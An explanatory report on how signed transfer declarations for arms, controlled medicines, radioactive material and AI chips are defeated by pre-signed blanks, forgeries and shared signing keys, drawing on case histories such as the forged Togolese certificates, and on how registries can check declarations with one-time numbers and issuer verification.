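# How signed transfer declarations fail, and how registries of controlled goods, AI chips and compute can check them

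## What a transfer declaration is, and what a registry learns from it

A transfer declaration is a signed statement that a named item has passed, or will pass, from one party to another. Governments ask for them when someone sells goods that could do serious harm if misused, such as firearms, radioactive sources, some medicines and, more recently, the processors that run large artificial intelligence (AI) models. An authority, or a body it trusts, may collect the declarations in a registry, which is a record of who holds which controlled items. Inspectors can use the registry to decide where to look, and investigators can use it to trace a lost item to its last recorded holder.

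The officials who keep a registry rarely see the goods change hands, so a typical entry rests on a signed document. The handover often happens abroad, and opening crates takes time even at home. *End-User Certificates* (Bromley and Griffiths 2010), a paper on small arms for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that British customs officials claimed to check 100 per cent of commercial firearm imports, but acknowledged that officers might look only at the documents when the importer was a well-known regular shipper. The risk is diversion, the movement of a lawfully sold item to a user or place that the authorities did not approve.

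### The papers behind one transfer

The arms trade has used transfer declarations since at least the 1950s, for example when a manufacturer sells rifles to another country's defence ministry.

1. The manufacturer signs an application for an export licence and sends it to the licensing authority of its own country. Officials there look at the goods, the quantity and the proposed buyer.
2. The ministry signs and stamps an end-user certificate, a document in which the buyer, or the buyer's government, names the final user and usually promises not to pass the goods on. The manufacturer attaches it to the application, and licensing officials can check it with the ministry, often through their embassy. A private buyer would sign an end-use statement instead, and its government would add an international import certificate. With that certificate, according to the Small Arms Survey's *Who's Buying?*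 (2008), the government confirms that it knows of the purchase and does not object, but accepts no restriction on what happens to the weapons later.
3. The licensing authority weighs the risk of diversion and issues the licence. Customs officers at the port of export check the shipment against it.
4. A carrier signs the transport papers and moves the rifles, sometimes through other countries, whose customs officers may check them again. The exporting state has by now lost its direct control over the cargo.
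5. Customs officials in the buyer's country sign a delivery verification certificate to confirm that the shipment arrived. The manufacturer hands it to its own licensing authority, if that authority asked for one. In 2008 Belgian exporters had three months after delivery to supply such proof, and Italian exporters had 180 days.
6. Where a registry exists, its officials compare the papers and enter the ministry as the holder of the rifles.

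The ministry signs the end-user certificate before the rifles leave the factory, so the certificate is a promise. The delivery confirmation is the only one of these documents in which the receiving country states that something has already happened, and governments have treated it as optional. Bromley and Griffiths compared the guidelines of the European Union, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. All three list the buyer's signature and the date of issue as essential parts of a certificate, and a commitment to confirm delivery as optional. The Small Arms Survey found that the governments of the ten leading small arms exporters underused delivery verification and largely neglected checks on use after delivery. Berkol and Moreau (2009), in *Post-Export Controls on Arms Transfers*,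 reported that nobody checked the great majority of transfers once the goods had left.

Those findings are old, and practice has changed somewhat. The United States began inspecting exported arms on the buyer's territory in 1990, and other states have since adopted the method, according to *Good Practice Guide on Post-Shipment On-Site Inspections of Military Materiel* (Varisco and Bromley, 2022). But controls still depend heavily on documents. In *The Arms Trade Treaty Preventing Diversion Through End-Use and End-User Controls*, Domit, Stohl and colleagues (2025) still treat end-user documents as a key tool against diversion, and warn that poorly applied controls contribute to it.

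### What a signature proves

A reader may take the signature on a declaration as proof of five things: who signed it, when they signed, what the text said then, that the signer had the authority to sign, and that the statement is true. An ink signature is direct evidence only of who signed.

To establish who signed a declaration, an official needs something to compare the signature with. *Supplement No. 3 to Part 748*, from the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out what a foreign buyer must put in a signed statement. BIS accepts preprinted names and addresses, as on a letterhead, but does not count them as evidence of the signer's identity, the country of destination or the use of the goods. To try to tie the document more closely to the signer, the Swedish authorities in 2010 printed their own certificates on banknote paper, had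 exporters pass them to the customer, and received the signed copy through the Swedish embassy in the buyer's country.

The date on a declaration is only more text, and whoever fills in the form can write any date. Electronic signatures do not remove the difficulty. Barker (2009), in *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness*, guidance from the US standards agency NIST, explains that a signing time inside a signed message gives no assurance unless the reader has separate grounds to trust the clock. Barker's remedy is a time-stamping service that both sides trust. If the signer includes a fresh stamp from the service in the message, the reader knows that the signature came after the time on the stamp. A further stamp, which the service puts on the message once it carries the signature, shows that the signature already existed by then. The signing must have happened between the two.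 (NIST proposed in 2025 to withdraw the guidance, because NIST (2025) considered newer standards from other bodies more complete.)

Even a true date may also be little help in judging the transfer in question. Under US rules (eCFR, *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser*), an exporter can support several licence applications with one signed statement from a buyer. The exporter must file the earliest application within a year of the signature and can file others for up to four years. An official who reads the statement in its fourth year is reading a genuine but three-year-old account of the buyer's intentions. The buyer must send a new statement if the facts or intentions change, but the official again relies on the buyer to do so.

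Someone can add a quantity or a destination to a form signed in ink without changing how the signature looks. US rules forbid any correction or addition after signing, and the exporter must certify on the official form that nobody made one. The authority therefore relies on the exporter's signature for assurance that the text another party signed is unchanged. A digital signature protects the text better because the signer computes it from the text with a secret key, so the check fails if the text is later changed. The check shows whose key produced the signature, but not who used the key.

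A licensing officer cannot tell from the document alone whether the signer had authority to sign it. The US rules require a "responsible official", someone who has personal knowledge of the information, can bind the company and controls what happens to the goods. This official cannot delegate signing to an agent. To apply such a test, the officer must know who holds which post in a foreign firm or ministry. Bromley and Griffiths recommended that states exchange the names of the ministries that issue certificates, contact details for officials and sample forms. By September 2009, 47 of the 56 OSCE states had exchanged sample forms, which help an officer recognise the correct form but don't show who is authorised to sign it.

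A signature cannot settle whether the statement is true. A buyer who signs the US statement certifies that the facts are correct "to the best of our knowledge" and promises not to resell the goods against the rules. BIS warns of fines and prison for false statements, which gives an honest signer a reason to be careful and investigators grounds for a case afterwards.

Goods can go to a different country from the one named in their paperwork, as happened in a 2005 sale of surplus Bosnian weapons. Bromley and Griffiths reproduce a Swiss import certificate that covered 30,000 assault rifles, along with machine guns and 59 million rounds of ammunition. Only 4,272 of the rifles went to Switzerland. Some machine guns may also have gone there, but the other arms exported on the certificate went to Iraqi government forces. The broker cancelled the Swiss import papers only after the last shipment to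 Iraq, and the Swiss authorities learned of the cancellation after the legal deadline. He maintained that he had no part in the Iraqi shipments and that someone else had used the papers without his knowledge. Swiss authorities opened an investigation in late 2007. Whoever was responsible, a Bosnian official who checked that the certificate was Swiss would not have learned from this that arms were going to Iraq.

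### AI chips and the logic of export licences

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models. The best-known type is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Data centres use GPUs for machine learning because these chips perform many calculations in parallel, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026). Manufacturers usually sell AI chips inside servers, which are computers that each hold several chips. A data centre may run thousands of servers in one building.

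Whether an exporter needs a US licence for such a server depends on the chip inside, the buyer and the destination. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the rules before November 2026. Exporters needed a licence to ship advanced chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one to ship them anywhere else if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The headquarters test dates from November 2023, according to a legal note on Mondaq.

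So an exporter could send a server to a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia without a licence, but needed one to send the same server to a Chinese group's subsidiary there. (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that a US rule of November 2026 has since added Malaysia and four other countries to the list.) The exporter learned the destination and the ownership largely from the buyer, so a buyer who wanted chips for a forbidden customer could avoid a licensing officer's review by misstating either one.

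Even an honest answer about where a customer is located can depend on which address is used. In November 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, stopped sorting its revenue by customers' billing addresses and began to sort it by their headquarters. IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners With Access to Its Most Advanced* reports that the change moved a further $7.9 billion of 2024 billings to customers with headquarters in China. Nvidia cautions that the headquarters, the end user and the shipping destination may all differ. The figure gives some measure of how much the choice of address can change the answer, but it is not evidence of diversion.

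Declarations also matter where a licence is required. In January 2026 BIS published a rule in the Federal Register (2026) that opened case-by-case review for some chips bound for China, including Nvidia's H200. Applicants must include specified certifications and supporting data, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. US rules require the buyer's statement described earlier by default only for certain major military equipment, not for AI chips, but BIS can ask for it in other cases.

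As of December 2026, nobody appears to keep a public worldwide registry of who owns AI chips, although researchers have proposed registries of several kinds. National authorities may not even have a list of importers. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had asked the United States for the names of Nvidia's data centre customers. On 1 December 2026 he told parliament that his government wanted the names for a public registry, so that officials could watch for onward shipments. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

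### A sale of 1,000 servers

Suppose such a registry exists, and a seller declares the transfer of 1,000 servers, each with eight AI chips, to a buyer in a third country. The buyer runs a data centre there. One of the buyer's directors signs a declaration that states the model, the quantity and the address of the data centre, and promises not to resell the servers or move them elsewhere. The registrar enters 8,000 chips under the buyer's name.

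UKNIP's *Nvidia chip sales to Chinese-owned firms under scrutiny* mentions a non-binding letter of intent for 300 Nvidia B300 servers at $120 million, or $400,000 each. At that rate, the 1,000 servers would cost about $400 million. The sale would still be small compared with the suspected illicit trade. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The sale's 8,000 chips would be less than 2 per cent of that.

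The registrar has a transfer declaration, on paper or in a file, with the director's name at the bottom. It could mislead the registrar in three ways.

- The director may have signed a pre-signed form, a genuine form with the details still blank, and someone else may have written in the 1,000 servers months later. Arms traffickers have bought blank end-user certificates in this state for as little as $200, according to the Small Arms Survey.
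- The declaration may be a forged document. Perhaps the director never saw it, or signed for 100 servers and a forger added a zero.
- The director may have signed the finished text on the correct day, with full authority, knowing that the servers would leave for another country within the week. The buyer may even be a front company, a real, registered firm that buys in its own name for a hidden customer. If the registrar telephones to ask whether the signature is genuine, the director will truthfully answer yes.

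## Forms signed before the transfer takes place

An official or licence holder who leaves a pre-signed form with someone else may never hear of the transfer it is later used to support. Checks on the document will find nothing wrong, because the signature matches the specimen, the stamp and letterhead are real, and the signer had the authority to sign. A licensing officer would have to ask the signer about the particular transfer to find out that the details were filled in after signing.

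### Blank end-user certificates

The certificate that the Small Arms Survey priced at $200 was Rwandan and was acquired in 2003. An authorised representative of the Rwandan Defence Ministry had signed it on the ministry's letterhead, but it lacked a contract number, a date, a supplier's name and a description of the goods. A trafficker could add these after arranging a sale to another buyer. The document was also simple enough that he could copy the signed sheet and use it for several orders.

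The evidence for the price is thin because it comes from one observer, Johnson-Thomas, who reported fees ranging from $200 for the Rwandan certificate to $2,000 for one signed by an official in Chad. The Survey describes the Rwandan episode as "pseudo-illicit trafficking", and its account of the certificate mentions no shipment. The episode is good evidence that an official was willing to sell a blank certificate, but it cannot establish the usual price. The Survey also reports that traffickers widely used certificates from corrupt officials after the cold war, especially in Africa, though some of those may not have been blank.

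Exporting states could have exposed most of these certificates by asking the importing country about them. An official who sells a certificate at the low price does not promise to defend it, and will not claim it is valid if the exporting state asks whether the ministry is really buying the rifles. For a much higher fee, sometimes a percentage of the deal, a corrupt official will also vouch for the certificate to anyone who asks. The Survey calls this "full service" and considers it much rarer. Blank certificates therefore work mainly because exporting states often don't ask.

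### Blank forms in medicine

Pharmacies and hospitals in the United States order the most tightly controlled medicines on Form 222, which the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) issues. The paper form dates from 1971 and originally came in triplicate. DEA's *New Single-Sheet Format for U.S. Official Order Form* (2019) replaced this with a single sheet and gave buyers two years to switch. The paper system is still in use, and *DEA Fine Tunes Power of Attorney and DEA-222 Requirements* (Houck, 2026) reports that DEA has corrected several provisions that the 2019 rule overlooked.

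US law already ties each Form 222 to one buyer. According to DEA's *Controlled Substances Ordering System (CSOS) Modernization* (2023), the government must enter the buyer's name before it issues the form, and nobody else may use it to obtain controlled drugs. The supplier, drugs and quantities are filled in later, so a pharmacist can still sign first and leave those details to a colleague.

Courts and agencies have published few, if any, findings that someone pre-signed a Form 222. The evidence is better for pre-signed prescriptions, which work in a similar way, since a doctor's signature authorises a pharmacist to hand drugs to a named patient.

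In the clearest case, a doctor's former office manager pleaded guilty in federal court in Hawaii and admitted that she had sold blank, signed prescriptions for nearly two years, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. The buyer, a former patient, used them to get more than 13,000 oxycodone pills. She told the judge that she knew he was in pain and that she had needed the money for her own addiction. The doctor did not have to take part in any of the sales because the forms were already signed.

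Two other cases ended in settlements, which are weaker evidence because nobody had to prove the allegations.

- A doctor in San Antonio agreed in 2021 to pay $350,000 to resolve allegations that included pre-signing prescriptions, according to a press release listed on DEA's *Pharmaceuticals/Pharmacists/Physicians* page.
- Practitioners in a US healthcare system pre-signed prescriptions and whole prescription pads, according to FDA Law Blog's *One Noncompliant Healthcare System Is Remediating its Controlled Substance Deficiencies*. The system did not admit liability. It did admit that some of its Form 222s contained errors, but errors can be of many kinds, and the admission is not evidence that anyone signed those forms early.

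### Why people sign early without meaning harm

A controlled transfer often needs the signature of one of a few named people, who may be on holiday, ill or at another site. If the pharmacist authorised to sign is away on Thursday and stock will run out by Friday, a colleague can fill in a blank form that the pharmacist signed in advance. The pharmacist may have good reason to trust that colleague.

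Paper forms also take time to travel. In its rule on electronic orders, DEA put the time between completing a Form 222 and receiving the drugs at one to three days. Many suppliers already knew from an electronic message what the buyer wanted, but could not fill the order until the paper form arrived. Staff in that position may come to see the signature as a formality that delays a decision already made.

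A signed blank form is dangerous even in an honest office, because anyone who finds it can use it. A signer who doesn't keep count of the blanks may not notice that one is missing.

Letting more people sign in their own names is a safer way to handle a signer's absence. Under DEA's rules for electronic orders, a pharmacy can give one of the signer's colleagues power of attorney, which is written authority to sign on its behalf. That colleague can then obtain a separate signing certificate, so orders do not have to wait for the signer to return and the record shows who placed them.

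### Shared keys and passcodes

An electronic order has no blanks to fill in after signing, because the digital signature covers the finished text. But the secret key used to sign it is usually stored on a computer or a small device called a token, and people in an office can share a key just as they can share a stack of signed forms.

The rules of DEA's electronic Controlled Substances Ordering System explicitly forbid this. Only the certificate holder may use the private key, and the holder must make sure that nobody else does. DEA's *Pine Pharmacy; Decision and Order* (2026) found that a pharmacy in Ocala, Florida, broke the rule between 15 May 2023 and 9 April 2024, when someone other than the certificate holder used the pharmacy's certificate and key to order controlled drugs while the holder was absent.

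The pharmacy did not ask for a hearing, so DEA treated the allegations as admitted without hearing a defence. DEA did not state in its decision what quantity of drugs was ordered this way, or that any of those orders were diverted. It revoked the pharmacy's registration, but in explaining the penalty it relied on its finding that the pharmacy had also filled at least 269 prescriptions without resolving signs of abuse. The case therefore gives little idea of the penalty for a pharmacy that had only shared a key.

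A California case shows how much a dishonest employee with the means to place orders can steal. According to Pharmacy Times' *Tip of the Week Responsibilities of the Pharmacist in Charge*, a technician at a Target pharmacy stole at least 216,630 tablets of a hydrocodone painkiller over two years. Pharmacy Times' *Is a Pharmacist-in-Charge Responsible for a Technician's Drug Diversion?* (2017) reports that she would order six bottles of 500 tablets. If every order was that size, she placed about 72.

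The state pharmacy board disciplined the pharmacist in charge, and he went to court. Justia's *Sternberg v. Cal. State Bd. of Pharmacy*, a summary of the appeal, reports that the judges held him strictly liable, so the board did not have to prove he knew of the thefts. They added that he could have averted them by restricting access to the ordering passcode or making sure that employees ordered only through the pharmacy's phone system. A passcode is cruder than a signing key but has the same weakness, since the supplier could tell that the order came from the pharmacy but not who had placed it.

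A shared key can do more damage than a signed blank, which works for only one transfer, or a few if someone copies it. Anyone who has the key can sign any number of transfers until somebody cancels it, and every signature has the right date and covers the complete text.

### Tying a signature to one transfer

To stop someone from using an old or incomplete form, a registrar needs a signature that could only have been made for this transfer and at about this time. Cryptographers call the timing requirement freshness. The usual way to meet it is for the registrar to issue a one-time number, called a nonce, and require the signer to include it in the text being signed.

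For the sale of 1,000 servers, the procedure could run as follows.

1. The seller tells the registrar who the buyer is and which servers it plans to hand over, and lists the serial numbers of the 1,000 servers and the 8,000 chips inside them.
2. The registrar checks that the registry shows the seller as the holder of all these items. The registrar then generates a random number, N, records that it belongs to this transfer, and sends it to the buyer's director with an expiry time, say 48 hours later.
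3. The director reads the finished declaration and signs it. In symbols, the text is m = (N, seller, buyer, serial numbers, quantity, delivery address, expiry), and the signature is σ = Sign(k, m), where k is the director's secret key.
4. The registrar checks σ against the public key on file for the director. The registrar also checks that N belongs to this transfer, that nobody has used it before, that the 48 hours have not run out, and that the parties and serial numbers match the seller's list.
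5. If everything agrees, the registrar marks N as used and enters the buyer as the holder. The software must do both in a single step, or two copies that arrive together might both get through.

The number lets the registrar bound the time of signing without relying on the director's clock. The director cannot include N before the registrar issues it, at time t₁, and must have signed by the time the declaration arrives, at t₂. The director therefore signed between t₁ and t₂, which are at most 48 hours apart. The registrar's number and the record of arrival replace the two time stamps in Barker's scheme.

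N must be impossible to predict. If the registrar counted upwards, a director could prepare declarations in January with the numbers likely to come up in June. A random 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a director who signed a trillion guesses in advance would have a chance of about 3 in 10²⁷ of having signed the right one. N does not have to be secret once the registrar has issued it, because a thief who learns it still needs the director's key.

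The other parts of the text each serve a different purpose. The serial numbers identify the particular servers, since a signature for "1,000 servers" would otherwise fit any 1,000 servers. Without the seller's name, someone could use the signature to support a purchase from another firm. The quantity repeats what the list already shows, but it is the figure a busy director is most likely to read.

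Listing serial numbers also means signing later than in the arms trade, where a ministry may sign an end-user certificate before the manufacturer has built the rifles and assigned their numbers. A registry could keep that early certificate as a promise and ask for a second signature once the seller has packed the goods.

### What the number stops in the sale of 1,000 servers

| What happens | What the registrar does |
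|---|---|
| The director signs a stack of blanks in January, and a colleague completes one for this sale in June. | Rejects it. The blank has no number for this sale, and the signature check fails if the colleague adds one. |
| The director signs a form that has the right number but no serial numbers, and a colleague adds them. | Rejects it. The text has changed since the director signed. |
| An employee sends in a copy of the finished declaration to cover another 1,000 servers. | Rejects it. The number is already used, and the serial numbers belong to the first 1,000. |
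| The sale falls through, and someone submits the signed declaration four months later. | Rejects it. The number has expired. |
| The director signs the complete text within the 48 hours without reading it. | Accepts it. |
| An assistant signs the complete text with the director's token. | Accepts it. |

The protection is much weaker on paper. If the director signs in ink on a sheet that already has the number on it, a colleague can still write in the serial numbers afterwards. The registrar could reduce this risk by printing the full list on the sheet before sending it out, but would then have to check for additions by eye.

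A fresh signature does not prove that the servers have moved, either. The director could sign on Tuesday for a Wednesday delivery, and the lorry could then go somewhere else. The registrar could wait until the delivery date to issue the number, but would still need evidence from outside the director's office, such as confirmation from the people who unload the servers.

The number does change the kind of help that a smuggler has to buy. A corrupt official can sell a blank for $200 and take no further part. With one-time numbers, the smuggler needs somebody with a valid key to act during each transfer, which is closer to the Survey's "full service". That is harder to arrange and leaves a record of who was involved. But the smuggler may still be able to afford it, since even 1 per cent of a $400 million server sale would be $4 million.

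### Careless signers and borrowed keys

A director who approves dozens of declarations a week may sign whatever appears on the screen, and nobody will read a list of 9,000 serial numbers. Software can reduce the list to a short summary with the buyer, quantity and address. The director then has to trust the software, which might show 100 servers but submit 1,000 for signature. A separate signing device with its own small screen makes this deception harder if the director checks that screen before signing.

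Lending tokens is harder to prevent because it solves a real problem for the office, and a short expiry can encourage it. If a number lasts two hours and the director is on a long flight, the staff will want the director's token and its PIN. A forty-eight-hour expiry gives them time to find a deputy, but only if the firm has registered one with their own key.

A registrar could also require tokens that never release the key, so that a colleague could borrow a token but not copy it. A fingerprint reader would generally require the holder to be present. For large transfers, the registrar could ask for signatures from two people at different sites. These measures would not stop a director who wants somebody else to sign and is willing to help them do it.

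Investigators can later compare the times of the signatures with the certificate holder's whereabouts. The finding against Pine Pharmacy was based on orders sent under the holder's certificate when the holder was absent, a mismatch that the signatures alone could not have revealed.

Someone who keeps a signing key secure can still misuse it. NADDI, an association of US investigators of drug diversion, carries a report on a Pennsylvania pharmacist who owned four pharmacies and pleaded guilty to fraud charges. He admitted that he had obtained oxycodone and hydrocodone through deception in 2018 and 2019. According to the indictment, he ordered the drugs with his own certificate from a registered distributor, had them delivered to his pharmacies, left them out of the inventory and took them home. If the indictment is accurate, a one-time number would have made no difference, because the certificate's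 holder signed each order at the right time and the drugs arrived. The pharmacies' stock records would not have shown the deliveries, so an investigator would have had to check the distributor's records.

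## Forged certificates and altered licences

A forger can invent a certificate, alter a genuine one, or copy a genuine one and use it for further shipments. If an official asks the issuing office to check its files, the office will find no record of an invented certificate. It will find a record of an altered one, but with a different quantity, buyer or serial number. A reused copy will match the record in every detail, so the office can spot the fraud only if it also tracks earlier shipments.

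Altering a form takes little skill. ATF's *Scams Using Fraudulent or Manipulated NFA Registration Documents* (2015), a warning from the US firearms bureau, describes sellers who took an approved transfer form for a registered weapon and pasted a new serial number over the one on its tax stamp. They emailed the form to a dealer, asked for part of the price in advance and never delivered the weapon. The bureau advised dealers to magnify the image and look for the outline of the pasted number, and to check the licence number of any dealer named on the form through a free online service. That service can expose an invented dealer, but not a false serial number on a form that names a real dealer.

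### Eighteen certificates from Togo

In 1993 the UN Security Council banned arms sales to UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola's civil war. Bulgarian companies later exported arms worth about $14 million on certificates that named Togo as the buyer. The Council's *Final Report of the Monitoring Mechanism on Angola Sanctions* (2000) found reasonable grounds to conclude that all the arms were destined for UNITA. They included 6,300 anti-tank rockets, 100 anti-aircraft missiles, 20,000 mortar bombs and about 14 million rounds of small-arms ammunition.

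The Bulgarian government gave the UN investigators 18 end-user certificates. Suppliers had delivered all or some of the weapons listed on nine of them. The government said they had not filled the other orders because the money was missing. KAS Engineering, a company registered in Gibraltar, had presented the certificates through its representative in Sofia, with an affidavit stating that he could act for Togo's government. He had received some of the certificates from the captain of a flight from Togo and others by express mail from Dubai. The investigators identified the sender in Dubai as Victor Bout, whose airline flew most of the weapons out of Bulgaria.

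The investigators collected sample signatures and seals in Togo and compared them with the original certificates in Bulgaria. All 18 certificates and the affidavit were forgeries.

Togo's government denied issuing any of the 18 certificates. It admitted to one other, which Colonel Assani Tidjani, then the army chief of staff, had signed in July 1997 and handed to a UNITA representative. The investigators strongly believed that forgers had used it as a model, because the forgeries carried Tidjani's name and began to appear in the same month. The genuine certificate never turned up among the suppliers, so this evidence is circumstantial. The theory also cannot explain every forgery. The investigators found two more forged Togolese certificates in Romania, one of which had supported a sale of 2,000 assault rifles in March 1996, more than a year before Tidjani signed.

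A forger needed little more than one genuine Togolese certificate, because Togo's certificates were ordinary letters on headed paper whose only security features were a seal, a coat of arms and a signature. Some officials in eastern Europe did not know what a Togolese certificate should look like, and may not have questioned a text that mixed French and English.

The investigators accepted that Bulgarian officials had believed the certificates, but urged exporting countries to strengthen their checks. Their account does not mention anyone contacting Togo before the arms left. Bulgaria apparently did catch some forgeries. RFE/RL reported that, according to Bulgaria's UN envoy, officials had blocked sales after discovering false certificates from Zambia.

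An enquiry to Togo might have failed anyway, because the investigators concluded that the authorities there had consented to the scheme or taken part in it. Flight records could have been checked without Togo's help. The weapons left Burgas airport in Bulgaria on 38 flights, most of which had final destinations in the Democratic Republic of the Congo or Tanzania. The investigators mention only one that passed through Lomé, Togo's capital.

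### A police order from Panama

In November 2001 the ship Otterloo delivered Nicaraguan weapons to the AUC, a paramilitary group in Colombia. The cargo was 3,117 AK rifles and 5 million rounds of ammunition, according to a US Defense Intelligence Agency document. GIR, a firm in Guatemala, had obtained the weapons from Nicaraguan army and police sources with a false end-user certificate from Panama's national police.

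Two brokers claimed to represent the Panamanian police, according to *The Mechanics and Beauties of Gunrunning* (Leroy, 2014), a student paper that draws on a January 2003 report by the Organization of American States (OAS). They gave GIR a police purchase order that was also meant to serve as an end-user certificate. The OAS found that someone had used a blank order form and forged the signatures. A Nicaraguan official with specimen signatures to compare might have noticed the forgery.

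The captain gave customs officers in Mexico and Nicaragua bills of lading (a carrier's receipts for cargo) that listed Panama as the destination, but the one he gave officers in Colombia listed the Colombian port of Turbo. All three described the cargo as plastic balls, but the container counts were nine, fourteen and twenty-three. The ship may have loaded at two ports, since nine and fourteen make twenty-three, although Leroy treats the different counts as further evidence of deceit. The change of destination is harder to explain innocently, and the customs services could have found it by comparing their copies.

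In 2002 Panamanian officials complained that the Nicaraguan authorities had failed to authenticate the papers (StrategyPage, 2002). If Panama's account is right, a call to its police would have stopped the sale. The Panama News reports that Ori Zoller of GIR denied any forgery and sent journalists a copy of an import licence that he said Panamanian officials had signed. The OAS finding on the signatures supports Panama's account.

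The investigation came too late to stop the delivery. The UN crime office, UNODC, records that 23 trucks took the cargo inland from Turbo and that the AUC intercepted them. The Colombian authorities later captured seven people.

### Covert tests with radioactive material

Forgeries in the arms trade usually come to light because something else has gone wrong, so nobody knows how many succeed. Investigators who run a covert test make the false document themselves, so they can count how often it is accepted. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, has run several such tests on sales of radioactive material. Hospitals and industry use this material widely, but a terrorist could spread it with explosives in a "dirty bomb".

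A buyer of radioactive material needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from one of the states that regulate it themselves (39 in 2022). Regulators sort quantities by danger, using D for the smallest amount that could cause permanent injury. Category 3 runs from D to just under 10D, category 2 from 10D to just under 1,000D, and category 1 from 1,000D upwards. Two purchases of 6D are each in category 3, but together they total 12D, which is in category 2.

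Government Executive's *Undercover officials get license to buy dirty bomb materials* (2007) reports that, for the first test of a purchase, GAO investigators applied to the NRC in October 2006 in the name of a bogus business. They obtained a genuine licence and altered it so that it seemed to allow an unlimited quantity. Sellers agreed to supply the material, but according to Bellona (2007), the investigators never took possession of it, partly because they could not handle it safely.

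GAO tried again in 2016 with three invented companies, leasing empty premises for each, but obtained only one licence. Exchange Monitor reported that a state official had accepted assurances that the company would build its facilities and hire qualified staff later. The investigators altered this licence too and placed orders with two sellers. White (2016), writing for the NRC, acknowledged that the orders could have given GAO twice the authorised quantity.

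In the latest test, the investigators forged a licence and sent copies to two US sellers. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that both sellers accepted it, invoiced GAO and, once paid, shipped a category 3 quantity. An investigator inspected each shipment on arrival and refused it, so the material never left the control of the seller or the shipper. Two sales are too few to estimate how often a forgery would work. But NRC rules let sellers of category 3 material rely on a copy of the buyer's licence, so other sellers could have made the same mistake without breaking the rules. For categories 1 and 2, sellers had to check the licence with the regulator or through its database.

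GAO also tried to buy from abroad, to test US customs, but abandoned the attempt before any material was shipped. One foreign seller was ready to supply the material and asked the state regulator to verify the licence. The regulator saw that the licence was fraudulent and called the FBI. No US rule required the seller to check, and it lost the sale because it did.

GAO recommended that the NRC immediately require sellers to verify category 3 licences with the regulator. NRC officials told GAO that they could order sellers to telephone the regulator, but they saw insufficient basis for an emergency order and preferred to write a new rule. The two agencies disagreed about how much harm a category 3 source could do. The NRC counted prompt deaths and the immediate health effects of radiation, while GAO also counted deaths during evacuations and economic damage. GAO cited a 2019 accident at the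 University of Washington that involved less than a category 3 quantity of radioactive material and cost $156 million.

Dorman (2022), in *Proposed Rule*, asked the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to approve a rule requiring sellers to check category 3 licences in the database or with the issuing authority. The proposal seems to have gone no further, since a notice from the NRC (2024) describes what it "would have required". In October 2024 the NRC told The Washington Times (2024) that its existing requirements were adequate for every category.

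The weakness that GAO exploited therefore appears to have remained into 2026, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was revising its regulations as a whole. The NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) proposes new security rules for only the two most dangerous categories. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists 31 March 2027 as the planned date for the final version.

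### Why appearance is a poor guide

An official who has never seen a genuine Togolese certificate can't recognise a false one. In *Study on the Development of a Framework*, a paper for the UN on end-user controls, Wood and Danssaert (2011) warned that without an agreed format, officials in transit and destination countries have little means of telling whether a certificate is genuine.

Conflict Armament Research, a group that investigates weapons in conflict zones, examined a sample of papers from deliveries of arms and ammunition. Its *End-User Documentation* describes certification practices as "deeply inconsistent" and concludes that they increase the risk of illicit transfers. Inconsistent papers may be genuine, but they make forgeries harder to notice. In their 2025 brief on the Arms Trade Treaty, Domit and colleagues still see potential in end-user controls that governments have not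 used.

A standard form would help officials, but it would also give forgers a single design to copy. It would work best if officials also checked the document with the office that issued it.

### Checking with the issuer

| Fraud | Ask the issuing office | Compare specimen signatures | Check a single-use number | Search a licence database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented document | Works | Works if the imitation is poor | Works | Works |
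| Altered document | Works if the office states the original details | Fails if the signature is untouched | Works if the record includes the details | Works if the database shows the details |
| Reused copy | Works if the office tracks shipments | Fails if the signature is a good copy | Works | Works if the database tracks purchases |
| Genuine document from a corrupt official | Fails unless somebody else answers | Fails | Fails | Fails |

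Suppose the buyer's director in the server sale signed for 100 servers and a forger changed the figure to 1,000. The registrar should telephone the director to confirm the quantity, using a number from the registry's own files or from an embassy, never one printed on the declaration. In 2001 a UN panel on Liberia recommended a standard certificate that included the signing authority's telephone number, according to Wood and Danssaert. A printed number would save an honest official time, but a forger could print an accomplice's number instead.

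The registrar should also ask how many servers the director signed for. A director asked only "Did you sign this declaration?" may remember signing something and say yes.

A call requires little beyond staff time, although a foreign ministry may take days or weeks to reply. The larger problem is that if checking is voluntary, sellers who check will lose business to those who don't, so they have a reason not to call. The foreign seller who checked GAO's forged licence lost a sale, while GAO paid the two US sellers who accepted it.

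Specimen signatures and seals let an official check a document without waiting for a reply from the issuer. Someone has to collect them in advance and update them whenever the signatory changes. A close comparison may also require a trained examiner and the original paper, and many sellers see only a scan. The method cannot detect a zero added to a genuine licence, because the director's signature is real.

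A single-use number, like the one in the server sale, can also protect a paper certificate. The importing government prints the number on the certificate and records the goods and quantity, and officials in the exporting country mark it as used. If a large order ships in instalments, the record must also show how much of the certified quantity remains, and officials should refuse any shipment that exceeds it.

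Every exporting country has to use the same list. If Bulgaria and Romania each kept their own, a trafficker could use the same certificate once in each. The importing government also has to maintain the list and answer queries, which may be hard for a small ministry. The UN investigators found that neither Togo nor Burkina Faso had a specific law on arms imports or a body with clearly defined responsibility for them.

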